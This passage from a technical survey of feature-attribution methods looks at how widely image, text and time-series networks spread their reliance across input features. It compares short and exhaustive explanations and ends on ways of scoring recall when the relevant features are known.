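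Average set size does not explain the remaining sixfold difference, because with the grey replacement the two networks had roughly equal numbers of available subsets (about 1,250 and 1,320, by the same estimate as before).

One reason for the drop may be that a blurred patch keeps colours and rough shapes, which some networks may go on using. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, fitted masks that keep as few pixels as possible while preserving a network's output. On ten images, the network's average probability for the original class was 0.93 when a blur filled the rest of the image and 0.68 when grey did. For a photograph of a spaniel, it fell from 0.93 to 0.34. The masks had been fitted with blurred surroundings, so the pixels they kept were sufficient only together with the blur. Alternatively, grey may disturb the network, as in the invented example.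 The drop in confidence alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Blacking out patches does clearly disturb ResNet-50. When Jain and colleagues did this, the irrelevant labels it gave were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze" and "carton". Its predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first, which shouldn't happen if the network is only losing evidence. In another test, they removed the patches that an attribution ranked highest and checked how soon the prediction changed. ResNet-50's own attribution did no better than a random ranking. The black patches did enough damage to hide any difference between removing important and unimportant patches.

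A vision transformer can leave patches out of its input altogether, which largely avoided the disturbance caused by blacking them out. But when such a transformer is compared with a convolutional network whose patches are blacked out, a difference in the results could come from how the patches were removed rather than from how many patches each model's decision rests on.

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by how far the overall mix of predictions shifts. Let p_c be the share of complete inputs that the network assigns to class c, and q_c the share when some features are removed at random. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

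Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c)

The bias is zero if the network predicts the same mix of labels for altered scans as for complete ones. If it labels half of all complete scans "healthy" but 90% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A bias like this would distort any measure of spread in opposite ways for the two classes. A healthy scan would seem to need almost no visible patches to keep its label, while a scan with a tumour would seem to need many.

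Their correction, MCal, adjusts the network's outputs without changing the network itself. If z is the list of raw class scores for an altered input, MCal replaces it with Wz + b, where the matrix W and the list b are fitted so that altered inputs get the same label as the complete originals. It works best with a separate W and b for each fraction of features removed. In one of their three tests on medical images, the bias was 0.170 for an unmodified vision transformer, 0.150 for a version that could ignore missing patches, and 0.009 with MCal. The drop from 0.170 to only 0.150 suggests that leaving patches out corrects the bias less fully than the ImageNet results implied.

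Using MCal to compare spread could hide real dependence on the missing features along with the bias, because MCal is fitted to predict the original label even when the altered input has lost all the evidence for it. Sridhar and colleagues also point out that it isn't known how missingness bias varies with the architecture and the variety in the data. We would need to know this to separate bias from spread in the figures above.

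### Larger and newer image networks

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, measured sufficient sets in fifteen larger networks. They objected to Jiang and colleagues' definition of these sets because a set that keeps 90% of the original confidence can still produce a different prediction if another class scores higher.

How serious this objection is depends on the network's original confidence. If that was above 0.56, then 90% of it is more than 0.5, so no other class can be ahead. If it was 0.4, a set qualifies with 0.36, even though another class could have 0.5. The objection applies more strongly to sub-explanations, which have to keep only half of the original confidence. Half is never more than 0.5, so the threshold alone never guarantees that the original class still ranks first.

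Kelly and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels that makes the network choose the same class as it does for the whole image. Their software, ReX, divides the image into four regions, covers different combinations of them and records which combinations preserve the prediction. It then subdivides the useful regions and tests those in the same way. ReX repeats this whole procedure with new random divisions, twenty times by default, to score how responsible each pixel is for the prediction. It then starts with a blank image and adds pixels in order of their scores until the original class returns. The resulting set is only approximately minimal because finding the true minimum would take too much computation.

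This definition has the opposite weakness. With 1,000 classes, one can come first with very little confidence, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some of their sets have very low confidence. They measure which features are enough for the predicted class, but it may take more features to preserve the confidence, which is what Jiang and colleagues measure.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, the average sets covered the following shares of the image.

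| Family (three networks each) | Type | Share of the image needed |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | Convolutional | 5–8% |
| EVA | Very large transformers | 5–7% |
| ViT | Transformers | 10–16% |
| ResNet152 | Convolutional | 13–14% |
| Inception | Older convolutional | 23–25% |

Convolutional networks are at both ends of the table, and the ordinary vision transformers are close to ResNet152, so the type of architecture is a poor predictor of how many pixels a network needs. Networks within a family can also differ considerably. One of the two ViT-Huge models needed 15.6% of the image and the other 10.3%. The families also differ in size and pre-training data, so the differences in the results can't be attributed to any one design feature. Kelly and colleagues did not count sub-explanations, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the finding about batch normalization.

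They suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, and call the largest networks "myopic". But they also observe that a network with a small set must be able to recognise an image that is about 95% blank, and that set size seems to be a good indicator of robustness to such images. These readings lead to different conclusions about how widely the network spreads its reliance across the image. The results show how few pixels are sufficient, but a network that can recognise an image from 5% of its pixels might use many more when the whole image is visible.

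Misclassified images needed sets that were 2.6 percentage points larger than those for correctly classified images, after allowing for differences between the networks. A comparison of spread could therefore slightly favour the more accurate network, unless it includes only images that both networks classify correctly.

### Whether networks rely on the same parts of an image

Two networks could need the same number of patches but rely on different ones. Jiang and colleagues checked for this with what they call cross-testing, in which an attribution from one network is tested on another. They used iGOS++, which fits a mask to the image, to rank the image's regions for the first network. Starting from a blurred image, they revealed the regions in that order to the second network and averaged its confidence across the steps. They rescaled this average, called the insertion score, so that 0 corresponds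 to the fully blurred image and 1 to the complete one.

ConvNeXt-T and VGG19, an older convolutional network, each scored about 0.95 on the rankings made for it. On each other's rankings, ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 but VGG19 scored only 0.65. Jiang and colleagues concluded that older networks use fewer features, most of which newer networks use too. Alternatively, VGG19 may handle partly blurred images less well when the order of the regions isn't ideal for it.

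With Score-CAM, their second attribution method, ConvNeXt-T scored 0.63 on its own ranking and 0.75 on VGG19's. A network's own ranking should suit it at least as well as another network's, so Score-CAM evidently worked badly on ConvNeXt-T. The lopsidedness under Score-CAM may therefore reflect the attribution method more than the networks. The iGOS++ results don't have this problem.

Cross-testing also needs a comparison with networks of the same design, because two copies trained from different random starting points won't rely on exactly the same regions either. For Swin-T, rankings from another copy gave an average score of 0.87, while rankings from other kinds of network mostly gave between 0.75 and 0.85, so architecture seems to make a modest difference.

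Trędowicz and colleagues found much less agreement when they compared the location of sufficient pixels directly. They divided the area that two masks shared by the total area that either covered. The result was 0.13 between a small vision transformer and ConvNeXt-T, and about 0.6 between repeated fits on the same network. Because the repeated fits used identical network weights, they show only that the fitting is fairly stable, not how much the masks of two separately trained copies of one architecture would differ.

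Pixels selected for one network can still be useful to another, even when their masks overlap little. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of the pixels from the transformer's mask and estimated the rest from them. ConvNeXt-T then gave the original class a probability of 54%, compared with 59% for the transformer itself. With ConvNeXt-T's mask, the probabilities were 60% for the transformer and 68% for ConvNeXt-T. But even randomly scattered pixels gave 44% for ConvNeXt-T and 52% for the transformer. A photograph contains the same evidence in many places, so the masks for two networks can select different pixels even when either set would work for both. In a picture with many strawberries, for instance, a fitted mask tends to keep one or a few of them.

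Preserving the probability of the predicted class required masks of about the same size for the two networks (1.7% of the image for the transformer and 1.2% for ConvNeXt-T). Preserving the network's internal summary of the whole image required 8.6% for the transformer and 2.8% for ConvNeXt-T. These sizes are averages over only ten images, but they suggest that a measure of spread can depend heavily on which output the experimenter wants to preserve.

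Kelly and colleagues also found little overlap. They measured it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The coefficient was 0.14 for the largest EVA network and Inception V4, and 0.30 for ConvNeXt-V2 and ViT-Large. The low values come partly from differences in set size. EVA's sets covered about 5% of the image and Inception's 23%, so their coefficient would have been only about 0.38 even if Inception's set had contained all of EVA's pixels.

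### Compact maps and pruned networks

It is tempting to skip these expensive searches and judge a network's spread from the appearance of its saliency maps. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, provide a way of measuring that appearance, called Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness, or MST-C. It takes the 20% of pixels with the largest scores, positive or negative, and connects them all with the shortest possible network of lines, the minimum spanning tree. It also draws the smallest convex outline around them. If V is the number of pixels, L the total length of the tree and A the area inside the outline, then

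MST-C = constant × (1/√A) × (V/L)

A high value means that the top pixels lie close together in a small part of the image.

On 250 photographs, the result depended mainly on the attribution method. With Grad-CAM, which enlarges a coarse map taken from a late layer of the network, the average was about a third higher for ResNet34 (265) than for VGG-16 (198), which suggests that ResNet34 concentrates on a smaller area. With integrated gradients, the averages were nearly equal, at 116 for ResNet34 and 118 for VGG-16, and a version of SHAP gave almost the same values.

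MST-C can't show which is right, because it always takes the same share of the pixels. It would measure the top 20% whether a network relied on fifty pixels or five thousand. Mesgari and colleagues present it as a measure of how easy a map is to read and say it is unrelated to whether the map is correct. They also traced one apparent difference between networks to an artefact. Another attribution method gave ResNet34 unusually compact maps, apparently because the network's shortcut connections skip pixels when they shrink the image, leaving isolated clusters in the map.

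Pruning offers a cleaner comparison because it leaves a network's architecture broadly the same. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and removed between 10% and 70% of its weights, starting with the smallest. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%.

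The maps became more concentrated with light pruning. Suwal and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is near 0 when all pixels have similar scores and near 1 when a few pixels account for almost all of the total score. The index peaked at about 10% pruning for plain gradients and about 20% for integrated gradients. They also tested faithfulness by removing the highest-scored pixels and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. Gradient maps did best in this test at 20% pruning. For integrated gradients, light pruning made little difference, and the best results came at 50–70%, well above the level at which those maps were most concentrated.

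A more concentrated map therefore wasn't always a more faithful one. The experiment also doesn't show whether pruning made the network rely on fewer pixels, since a network could use as many as before while its gradients became less noisy. Counting MSEs in the pruned networks would help answer that. Suwal and colleagues looked inside the network for the visual patterns behind its "parachute" predictions. With light pruning, these were mostly canopies and sky. From 30% pruning onwards, they were increasingly mixed with unrelated textures and water scenes, even though accuracy held up. Removing weights may have forced the network to combine several kinds of evidence in one pattern, which is different from using less evidence.

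### Spread in language models

For a language model that answers a question from a set of documents, the natural features are the sentences or passages it was given. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates how much each of them contributed to a response. It removes random selections of passages, and for each selection calculates how likely the model would have been to produce the same response. It then fits a simple linear model to the results:

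predicted score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if passage i was present and 0 if it was removed, the score is the log-odds of the original response, and wᵢ is the attribution of passage i. This linear model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the language model. The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the squared error plus λ Σ |wᵢ|, a penalty that sets small weights to exactly zero. If only a few passages matter, LASSO can find them with far fewer runs of the language model than there are passages.

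The number of non-zero weights is an imperfect measure of spread because it depends on λ, which the experimenter chooses. It can also mislead when passages repeat each other. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one of m passages containing the same fact is present and 0 otherwise, and that each passage is removed half of the time. With m = 2, the score is always 1 when the first passage is present and averages ½ when it is absent. The same is true of the second passage, so each has a weight of ½ before the penalty. Removing one passage at a time would identify neither, because the remaining passage would keep the score at 1.

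With m copies, the weight of each is 1/2^(m−1). With five copies it is 1/16, and a moderate penalty can set all five weights to zero. In the surrogate, the response would then appear to depend on none of the passages, although it depended on at least one of them being present. An auditor looking for every passage that supported a claim should therefore be careful about treating a zero weight as proof that a passage played no part.

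For long conversations, the number of features in an explanation depends on the unit of analysis. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few learned patterns. These patterns are also called features, but they are not parts of the model's input. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes each token, or fragment of a word, separately. At about 128 active patterns per token, a response of 351 tokens has roughly 45,000 activations. Der and colleagues averaged the model's activity over the whole response before describing it, which reduced the total to about 128 active patterns.

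Both cases used the same language model, so neither number measures how widely the model spreads its decision. The two descriptions also captured different things. In one example, the model said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9. The patterns for individual tokens concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while those for the averaged response included one for incorrect answers to number puzzles. Some properties of a response, such as the persona the model adopts, are spread across many tokens, and a list of the few strongest tokens could easily miss them.

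Information from many tokens can also collect at a few positions inside the model. Der and colleagues cite earlier findings that the activity at a full stop summarizes the preceding sentence, and that information about a multi-token name gathers at its last token. An attribution to internal positions might therefore mark only the full stop, while an attribution to the input would need to mark the words of the sentence, because they supplied the information stored there.

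## Producing a short explanation or an exhaustive one

An explanation can name the fewest features that account for the prediction, or it can try to name every feature that contributed to it. Measuring how much of the input a network needs doesn't determine which goal to choose. The two goals call for different methods largely because features can be redundant. When any one of several features would have been enough, a short explanation should name only one of them, while an exhaustive one should name them all.

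### Fitting a mask of a chosen size

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces Dynamask, which fits a mask to one time series at a time, such as 48 hours of readings for 31 measurements of a hospital patient. The mask gives each reading a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the reading and 0 replaces it with a baseline, such as a moving average of neighbouring readings of the same measurement. Replacing a reading can therefore remove a sudden jump in blood pressure while keeping the patient's usual level.

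An optimiser adjusts the mask to minimise

error + λ × area penalty

The error measures how far the network's prediction for the masked series is from its prediction for the complete one. The area penalty pushes the mask towards keeping a user-chosen fraction a of the readings. It is the sum of the squared differences between the mask values, sorted in ascending order, and a target list of zeros followed by ones, in which the ones make up the fraction a. With four readings and a = 0.5, the target is (0, 0, 1, 1), so a mask with the sorted values (0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9) has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.34. Because the values are sorted, the penalty controls only how many readings the mask keeps, and which ones it keeps depends on the error.

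The weight λ grows during the fitting, typically from 0.1 to 100 over 1,000 steps. At first the error dominates, and the mask values of useful readings rise. Later the penalty dominates and forces nearly every mask value to 0 or 1. Users who want the mask to select unbroken stretches of time can add a term that penalises jumps in its values from one time step to the next.

To find the smallest adequate mask, one repeats the fitting for a range of areas and takes

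a* = the smallest a for which the error stays below a threshold ε

The result is an extremal mask. The idea and the area penalty come from work on image networks. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) fitted masks covering between 5% and 80% of a picture, looking for the region that gave a class the highest score when the rest was blurred. In a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image, so the rest apparently counted against "porcupine". A mask that maximises the score leaves such evidence out. Dynamask penalises changes to the prediction in either direction, so it may have to keep evidence against the prediction as well. This matters to an auditor who wants to know what counted against a loan application the network approved.

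An extremal mask is the smallest only among the areas the user tries, and only if the optimiser finds the best mask for each area. In one of Dynamask's tests on synthetic data, exactly a third of the readings were relevant. Dynamask marked 32% of all the readings, and integrated gradients marked 87%. But Crabbé and van der Schaar searched only areas between 15% and 35%, so their mask could hardly have marked many more readings than it should. Someone explaining a real network would have to search a much wider range.

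### Penalties on the sum, and ranked lists

Many methods use the simpler L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the mask values. This penalty is the same for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1, 1), since both sum to 2, whereas the area penalty for a = 0.5 is 1 for the first mask and 0 for the second. Fong and colleagues also objected that different values of λ produce different masks, with no clear way to compare them.

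The difficulty is greater when comparing networks. Suppose network A's output is the sum of contributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from four features, and network B's is the sum of ten contributions of 0.1. A mask that maximises the output minus an L1 penalty keeps every feature whose contribution exceeds the penalty weight λ. With λ = 0.25 it keeps two features for A and none for B. With λ = 0.05 it keeps four for A and ten for B. The smallest mask that preserves 90% of the output keeps three features for A and nine for B, which reflects how widely each network's output is spread across its features.

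The easiest way to get a short explanation is to rank the features by an attribution and show the top k, but this list can include redundant features. Let f = 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The Shapley values are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, so the top two features are x₁ and x₂, which give an output of 0.7. The pair x₁ and x₃ gives the full output of 1. Optimising a mask that keeps two of the three features can find this pair because it evaluates features in combination. Ranked lists are convenient because the top five features are always among the top ten, whereas masks of different sizes are fitted separately, so a larger mask may leave out features that a smaller one includes.

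### Enough for the network, meaningless to a person

A short explanation may consist of features that people cannot recognize as evidence. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ranked the pixels of each image by backward selection, a method from *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The method starts with the complete image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least, so the pixels masked last rank highest.

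Keeping only the top 5% of pixels, about 51 out of 1,024, hardly changed the networks' accuracy. A ResNet18 classified 95.2% of complete images correctly, and 94.8% when only the top 5% of pixels remained. With a random 5%, its accuracy was 10%, which is chance level. Four people shown 100 images reduced to their top 5% were right 19.2% of the time. On ImageNet, an Inception network needed an average of 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the borders. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

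Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the remnants. The new ResNet18 networks classified 95.0% of the remnants of test images correctly, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. They concluded that the sparse pixels carry real statistical patterns of the dataset. But the arrangement of the pixels might also reveal the class, because a network had already predicted it before the search selected which pixels to keep. Other networks trained on complete images did poorly on the remnants. A second ResNet18, for example, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Carter and colleagues inferred that different networks learn different patterns, but the result would also fit if the arrangement of the pixels encoded the class in a way specific to the first network.

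*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) reports similar results with text. Its procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word while the prediction stays the same. In one example, a reading-comprehension network received a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the procedure cut the question to the single word "did", the network gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's scores on a sample of such questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100 when they saw only the reduced versions.

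The order of removal can be just as odd. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the search removed "Broncos" first, although a reader needs that word to know which team the question is about. A word's importance can also change abruptly as other words are removed. In another question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. A search that removes one feature at a time can therefore end with a set of features quite different from those ranked highest at the start.

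These small sets explain the original prediction only if the network works the same way on the remnant as on the full input. Feng and colleagues attribute the small sets to overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a network to be unsure about meaningless fragments. When they trained their networks further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, the average reduced question in the reading task grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, while accuracy on complete questions stayed about the same (77.4% before and 78.0% after). The length of the shortest explanation thus depends partly on how a network handles fragments, which it may never encounter in use.

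If a network relies on the sky to recognise traffic lights, a faithful attribution has to show the sky. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce sensible-looking explanations could hide this kind of fault. They found that the network itself needed more pixels when they averaged several networks or dropped a random fifth of the pixels during both training and use.

### Masks that create evidence

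An optimiser that chooses which pixels to keep can also create evidence that was not in the image. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) took a photograph of a bird, for which a network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001, and fitted a mask for "frog". As they revealed the pixels in the mask's order, with grey everywhere else, the network's probability for "frog" averaged 0.71. The revealed pixels all came from the bird photograph, but the placement of the grey areas also carries information.

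So a mask that preserves a prediction isn't by itself proof that the visible pixels caused it, since the same method might have justified a different label just as well. Gupta and colleagues borrowed two requirements from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove false ones. For a given label, let p be the network's probability on the whole image, and g its average probability as the pixels appear in order of their scores. Then

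completeness = g/p and soundness = p/g

with both capped at 1, and with small floors so that negligible probabilities don't matter. A method has to produce a map for every label, and its scores for an image are those for its worst label.

In one picture, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With weak smoothing, Gupta and colleagues' masks raised these to 0.70 and 0.29. Completeness was perfect, but soundness for "desktop computer" was below one half because the mask more than doubled the probability it was supposed to explain. With stronger smoothing, the probabilities were 0.65 and 0.15, which lowered completeness for "desk" to 0.97 and raised soundness for "desktop computer" to almost 0.9. Across 1,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, reducing the smoothing penalty raised average completeness only from 0.84 to 0.87, while soundness fell from 0.84 to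 0.65. People had justified smoothing mainly because it makes maps look natural, but these results suggest that it also prevents some false explanations.

The test has two weaknesses. A method can score well on soundness by returning the map for the top label whatever label one asks about, and one of the methods in the comparison did this. A central spot, the same for every picture, also did surprisingly well, with a completeness of 0.64 and a soundness of 0.71, compared with 0.61 and 0.71 for iGOS++. Objects in photographs tend to be in the middle, so a map can score well without depending on the network.

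### One answer among several

Jiang and colleagues counted minimal sufficient explanations and showed that even a sound and readable short explanation may be one of many. Which one a reader sees can depend on details of the search. Carter and colleagues ran two search algorithms on networks trained on CIFAR-10. One found sets of pixels concentrated along the edges of the image and the other found sets with a different pattern, although every set was sufficient. For one network, many of the selected pixels lay along the bottom border only because of how the algorithm broke ties. Someone who saw only those maps could easily have concluded that the network relied especially on the bottom of the image.

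A short explanation may be enough for a reader who needs one adequate reason. But an auditor who finds no forbidden variable in a short explanation has learned very little, because the variable could be in another explanation.

### Collecting every relevant feature

One easy step towards a fuller answer is to reverse the purpose of the mask. As well as a mask that finds the readings that preserve the prediction, Crabbé and van der Schaar describe one that finds the readings whose removal changes it most, and they used this variant on their hospital data. In the OR network, where either of two features is enough, a preserving mask needs only one feature, but a deleting mask has to cover both before the output changes. In the AND network, deleting one feature changes the output, so a small deleting mask selects only one of the two, while a preserving mask needs both. Fitting both kinds of mask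 therefore finds all the relevant features in these two simple cases.

A more systematic approach is to find a sufficient set, remove it, and search again in what remains. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) gives the conditions that the resulting collection of sets must meet, with τ as the required confidence:

- each set gives a confidence of at least τ when the network sees nothing else;
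- no smaller set inside any of them does so;
- the features left over at the end give less than τ.

The sets never share a feature, because each search starts with all the earlier sets removed. This works for the OR network, where the first search finds one feature and the second finds the other. It fails when a feature is useful only together with one that has already been removed. In the earlier model, which outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, the first search might find {x₁, x₂}. Only x₃ remains, and it contributes just 0.1, so the process stops. It never finds {x₁, x₃}, so the collection misses x₃, one of the three features that contribute.

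The union of many overlapping sufficient sets, such as those from a beam search, would include x₃, but it would also accumulate mistakes. Suppose that ten of 100 features are relevant, and that each set contains two relevant features and one irrelevant feature, all drawn at random. A single set has a recall of 0.20 and a precision of 0.67. The union of ten such sets has an expected recall of about 0.89, but its precision falls to about 0.48 because nearly every set adds a different irrelevant feature. Features that appear in several sets are more likely to be relevant. In this example, a relevant feature appears in two of the ten sets on average, and an irrelevant one in about 0.11.

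Even the union of all minimal sufficient sets can omit a contributing feature if the threshold is below full confidence. If one feature supplies 90% of the output and another supplies 10%, a 90% threshold makes the first sufficient alone, so the second never appears in a minimal set.

Shapley values avoid the search for sets by giving every interchangeable feature a share of the credit, but the shares shrink as the number of duplicates grows. Suppose the output is 0.7 if any of ten features is present, plus 0.3 if an eleventh is. Each of the ten has a Shapley value of 0.07, and the eleventh has 0.30. A cut-off at 0.10 would keep only the eleventh feature, although the other ten account for 70% of the output. Combining the duplicates before applying the cut-off would prevent this, but that requires knowing which features are duplicates.

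### Scores that add up can still miss features

Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy the completeness axiom, which requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. The axiom constrains only this total, so it does not guarantee that nothing is missing from the explanation. It is unrelated to the completeness in Gupta and colleagues' test.

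Consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so that f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 0 at both points, and the scores must therefore sum to 0. The Shapley value of x₁ is

½ (1 − 0) + ½ (0 − 1) = 0

and x₂ also gets 0. Integrated gradients give the same result. Yet removing either feature changes the output from 0 to 1, so both are necessary to the prediction, and the recall of these perfectly complete scores is zero. Occlusion, which doesn't satisfy the axiom, gives each feature a score of −1 and finds both.

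Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result about what such scores can reveal. It covers any method that satisfies the completeness axiom and is also linear. Linear here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Suppose someone sees the scores for one input and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to a limited change in one feature, for instance "it rises" and "it falls". Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of recognising the first description in any network that fits it, and specificity the same for the second. Then

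specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where any complete method must give the score f(x) − f(x′), with x′ as the baseline. Two networks can have the same outputs at x and x′, and therefore the same score, even though the output rises around x in one and falls in the other. The proof for many features similarly keeps the behaviour near x and bends the function elsewhere until the score has any desired value. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question, and that the possible networks include enough such bent functions, as ordinary neural networks with ReLU units do.

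For recall, this means that a score of zero doesn't show that a network is insensitive to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which common methods give the right answer, or to someone who has further knowledge about the network. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, correctly identifies the effect of a sufficiently small change. The theorem is also consistent with Shapley values dividing the output according to their stated rules, since dividing the output relative to a baseline is different from measuring the effect of a local change. Most importantly, the theorem is a worst-case result. Every rule of inference fails for some networks, but these need not resemble trained ones.

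The evidence about trained networks is experimental. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five data tables and three image collections. They changed individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method performed close to guessing on images.

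Their alternative is to query the network directly. For ten features, and a network whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a specified sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That many runs is practical for testing one watermark but not every pixel in an image. The theorem doesn't apply to masking methods because they don't satisfy the axiom, but nobody has established in general when they are reliable.

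### Building the explanation into the network

Another way to get an explanation that accounts for the whole output is to construct the network so that its output is a sum of separate parts. If each part depends on one feature, the network can't represent features that work only in combination. For the AND of two features, let the parts be α₁ and α₂. The true output is 0 with either feature alone and 1 with both, so the total error over the three cases is

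|α₁| + |α₂| + |1 − α₁ − α₂|

which is at least 1 whatever the values. A single part that depends on both features together has no error. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, proved a lower bound of this kind for a family of functions with overlapping combinations, and calculated that it grows quickly with the number of features.

Sum-of-Parts therefore uses groups of features. It starts from an existing network and leaves it unchanged. A trained module proposes up to twenty groups, each with 20% of the image's patches. The existing network makes a separate prediction from each group, with the other patches masked. A second trained module then gives each group a weight, often exactly zero, and the final output is the weighted sum. Nobody has to label the groups, because both modules learn from the final predictions.

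Each group's contribution to the final output is exact. But the existing network is as opaque as before within a group, so a reader can't tell which patches in the group mattered, and some may not have. The explanation also describes the new network's decisions, not the original's. On ImageNet photographs the original was wrong 9.7% of the time and Sum-of-Parts 26.7%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 17% of the images. Someone who needs to explain decisions the original network has already made can't simply substitute the new one.

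You et al. also tested whether the shapes of the groups revealed the label, a risk with any method that chooses what a network sees. They trained another network to predict the label from the shapes alone. Its accuracy was no better than chance for Sum-of-Parts groups, but 13.4% for groups from one of the gradient-based methods.

In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) explain time-series networks without using masks. They train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each series from a few learned patterns. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of active patterns. Another term requires the network being explained to give the same output for the rebuilt series as for the original. To remove a pattern, they switch it off and rebuild the series, which should produce something more natural than a series with gaps. Further terms keep the patterns consistent in new combinations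 and encourage them to reflect what changes the network's output.

On synthetic data with planted signals, the full method had a recall of 0.689, averaged over cut-offs. Without the requirement that the network's output stay the same, recall fell to 0.489. An autoencoder trained only to rebuild the data from few patterns, without using the network, still reached 0.476. The structure of the data alone was therefore enough to reach about two thirds of the full method's recall. Similarly, PageRank, which also ignores the network, did well on the graph benchmarks. Oublal and colleagues also found that preferring few patterns too strongly makes the reconstruction worse, and a pattern lost in this way can't appear in the explanation.

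The table sets out the usual errors and the cost of each method.

| Method | What it tends to miss | What it wrongly includes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top k of a ranked list | Everything below the cut, including features that duplicates push down | Irrelevant features, if fewer than k are relevant | Almost nothing once the ranking exists |
| Mask with an L1 penalty | Redundant features, and those with effects smaller than λ | Pixels that create evidence by their arrangement | One fit for each λ |
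| Extremal mask | Equally good alternatives | Pixels that create evidence by their arrangement | One fit for each area; 16 to 50 seconds per series for Dynamask |
| Backward selection | Equally good alternatives | Features that are sufficient only in a fragment | About 500,000 runs for 1,024 pixels; far fewer with gradients and batches |
| Repeated removal of sufficient sets | Features that work only with one already removed | The mistakes of every search | One search per set |
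| Union of overlapping sufficient sets | Features worth less than the permitted loss of confidence | The mistakes of every search | Many searches |
| Shapley values | Features whose effects cancel, and duplicates with small shares | Features that matter only because the baseline is unnatural | One run per feature for each sampled order |
| Integrated gradients | Features whose effects cancel along the path | Many features with moderate scores | 20 to 300 gradient evaluations |
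| Sum-of-Parts | Features in groups with no weight | Unused patches within a group | Training, then about 20 runs |
| TimeSAE | Signals that its learned patterns don't cover | Patterns in the data that the network doesn't use | Training an autoencoder, then little per series |

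## Scoring recall when the relevant features are known

To measure how much an attribution method misses, an experimenter needs a list of the features it should find. Data with planted features provide such a list, although the network may not use every feature on it. The experimenter then has to combine the attribution scores and the list into a single number. The usual measures can differ so much that the same map has a recall of 0.19 by one and 1.0 by another.

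Suppose an input has ten features, three of them relevant, and an attribution ranks them as follows.

| Rank | Score | Relevant? | Recall down to this rank | Precision down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | yes | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | no | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.4 | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5–10 | 0 | no | 1.00 | 0.30 at rank 10 |

### Scores based on the ranking

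Recall at k is the share of the relevant features that are among the k highest-scored ones. In the example, recall at 3 is 0.67. The score depends only on how many relevant features are in the top k, so it would be the same if the irrelevant feature in second place had scored 0.99. It suits a display with room for k features, but which of two methods looks better can depend on k.

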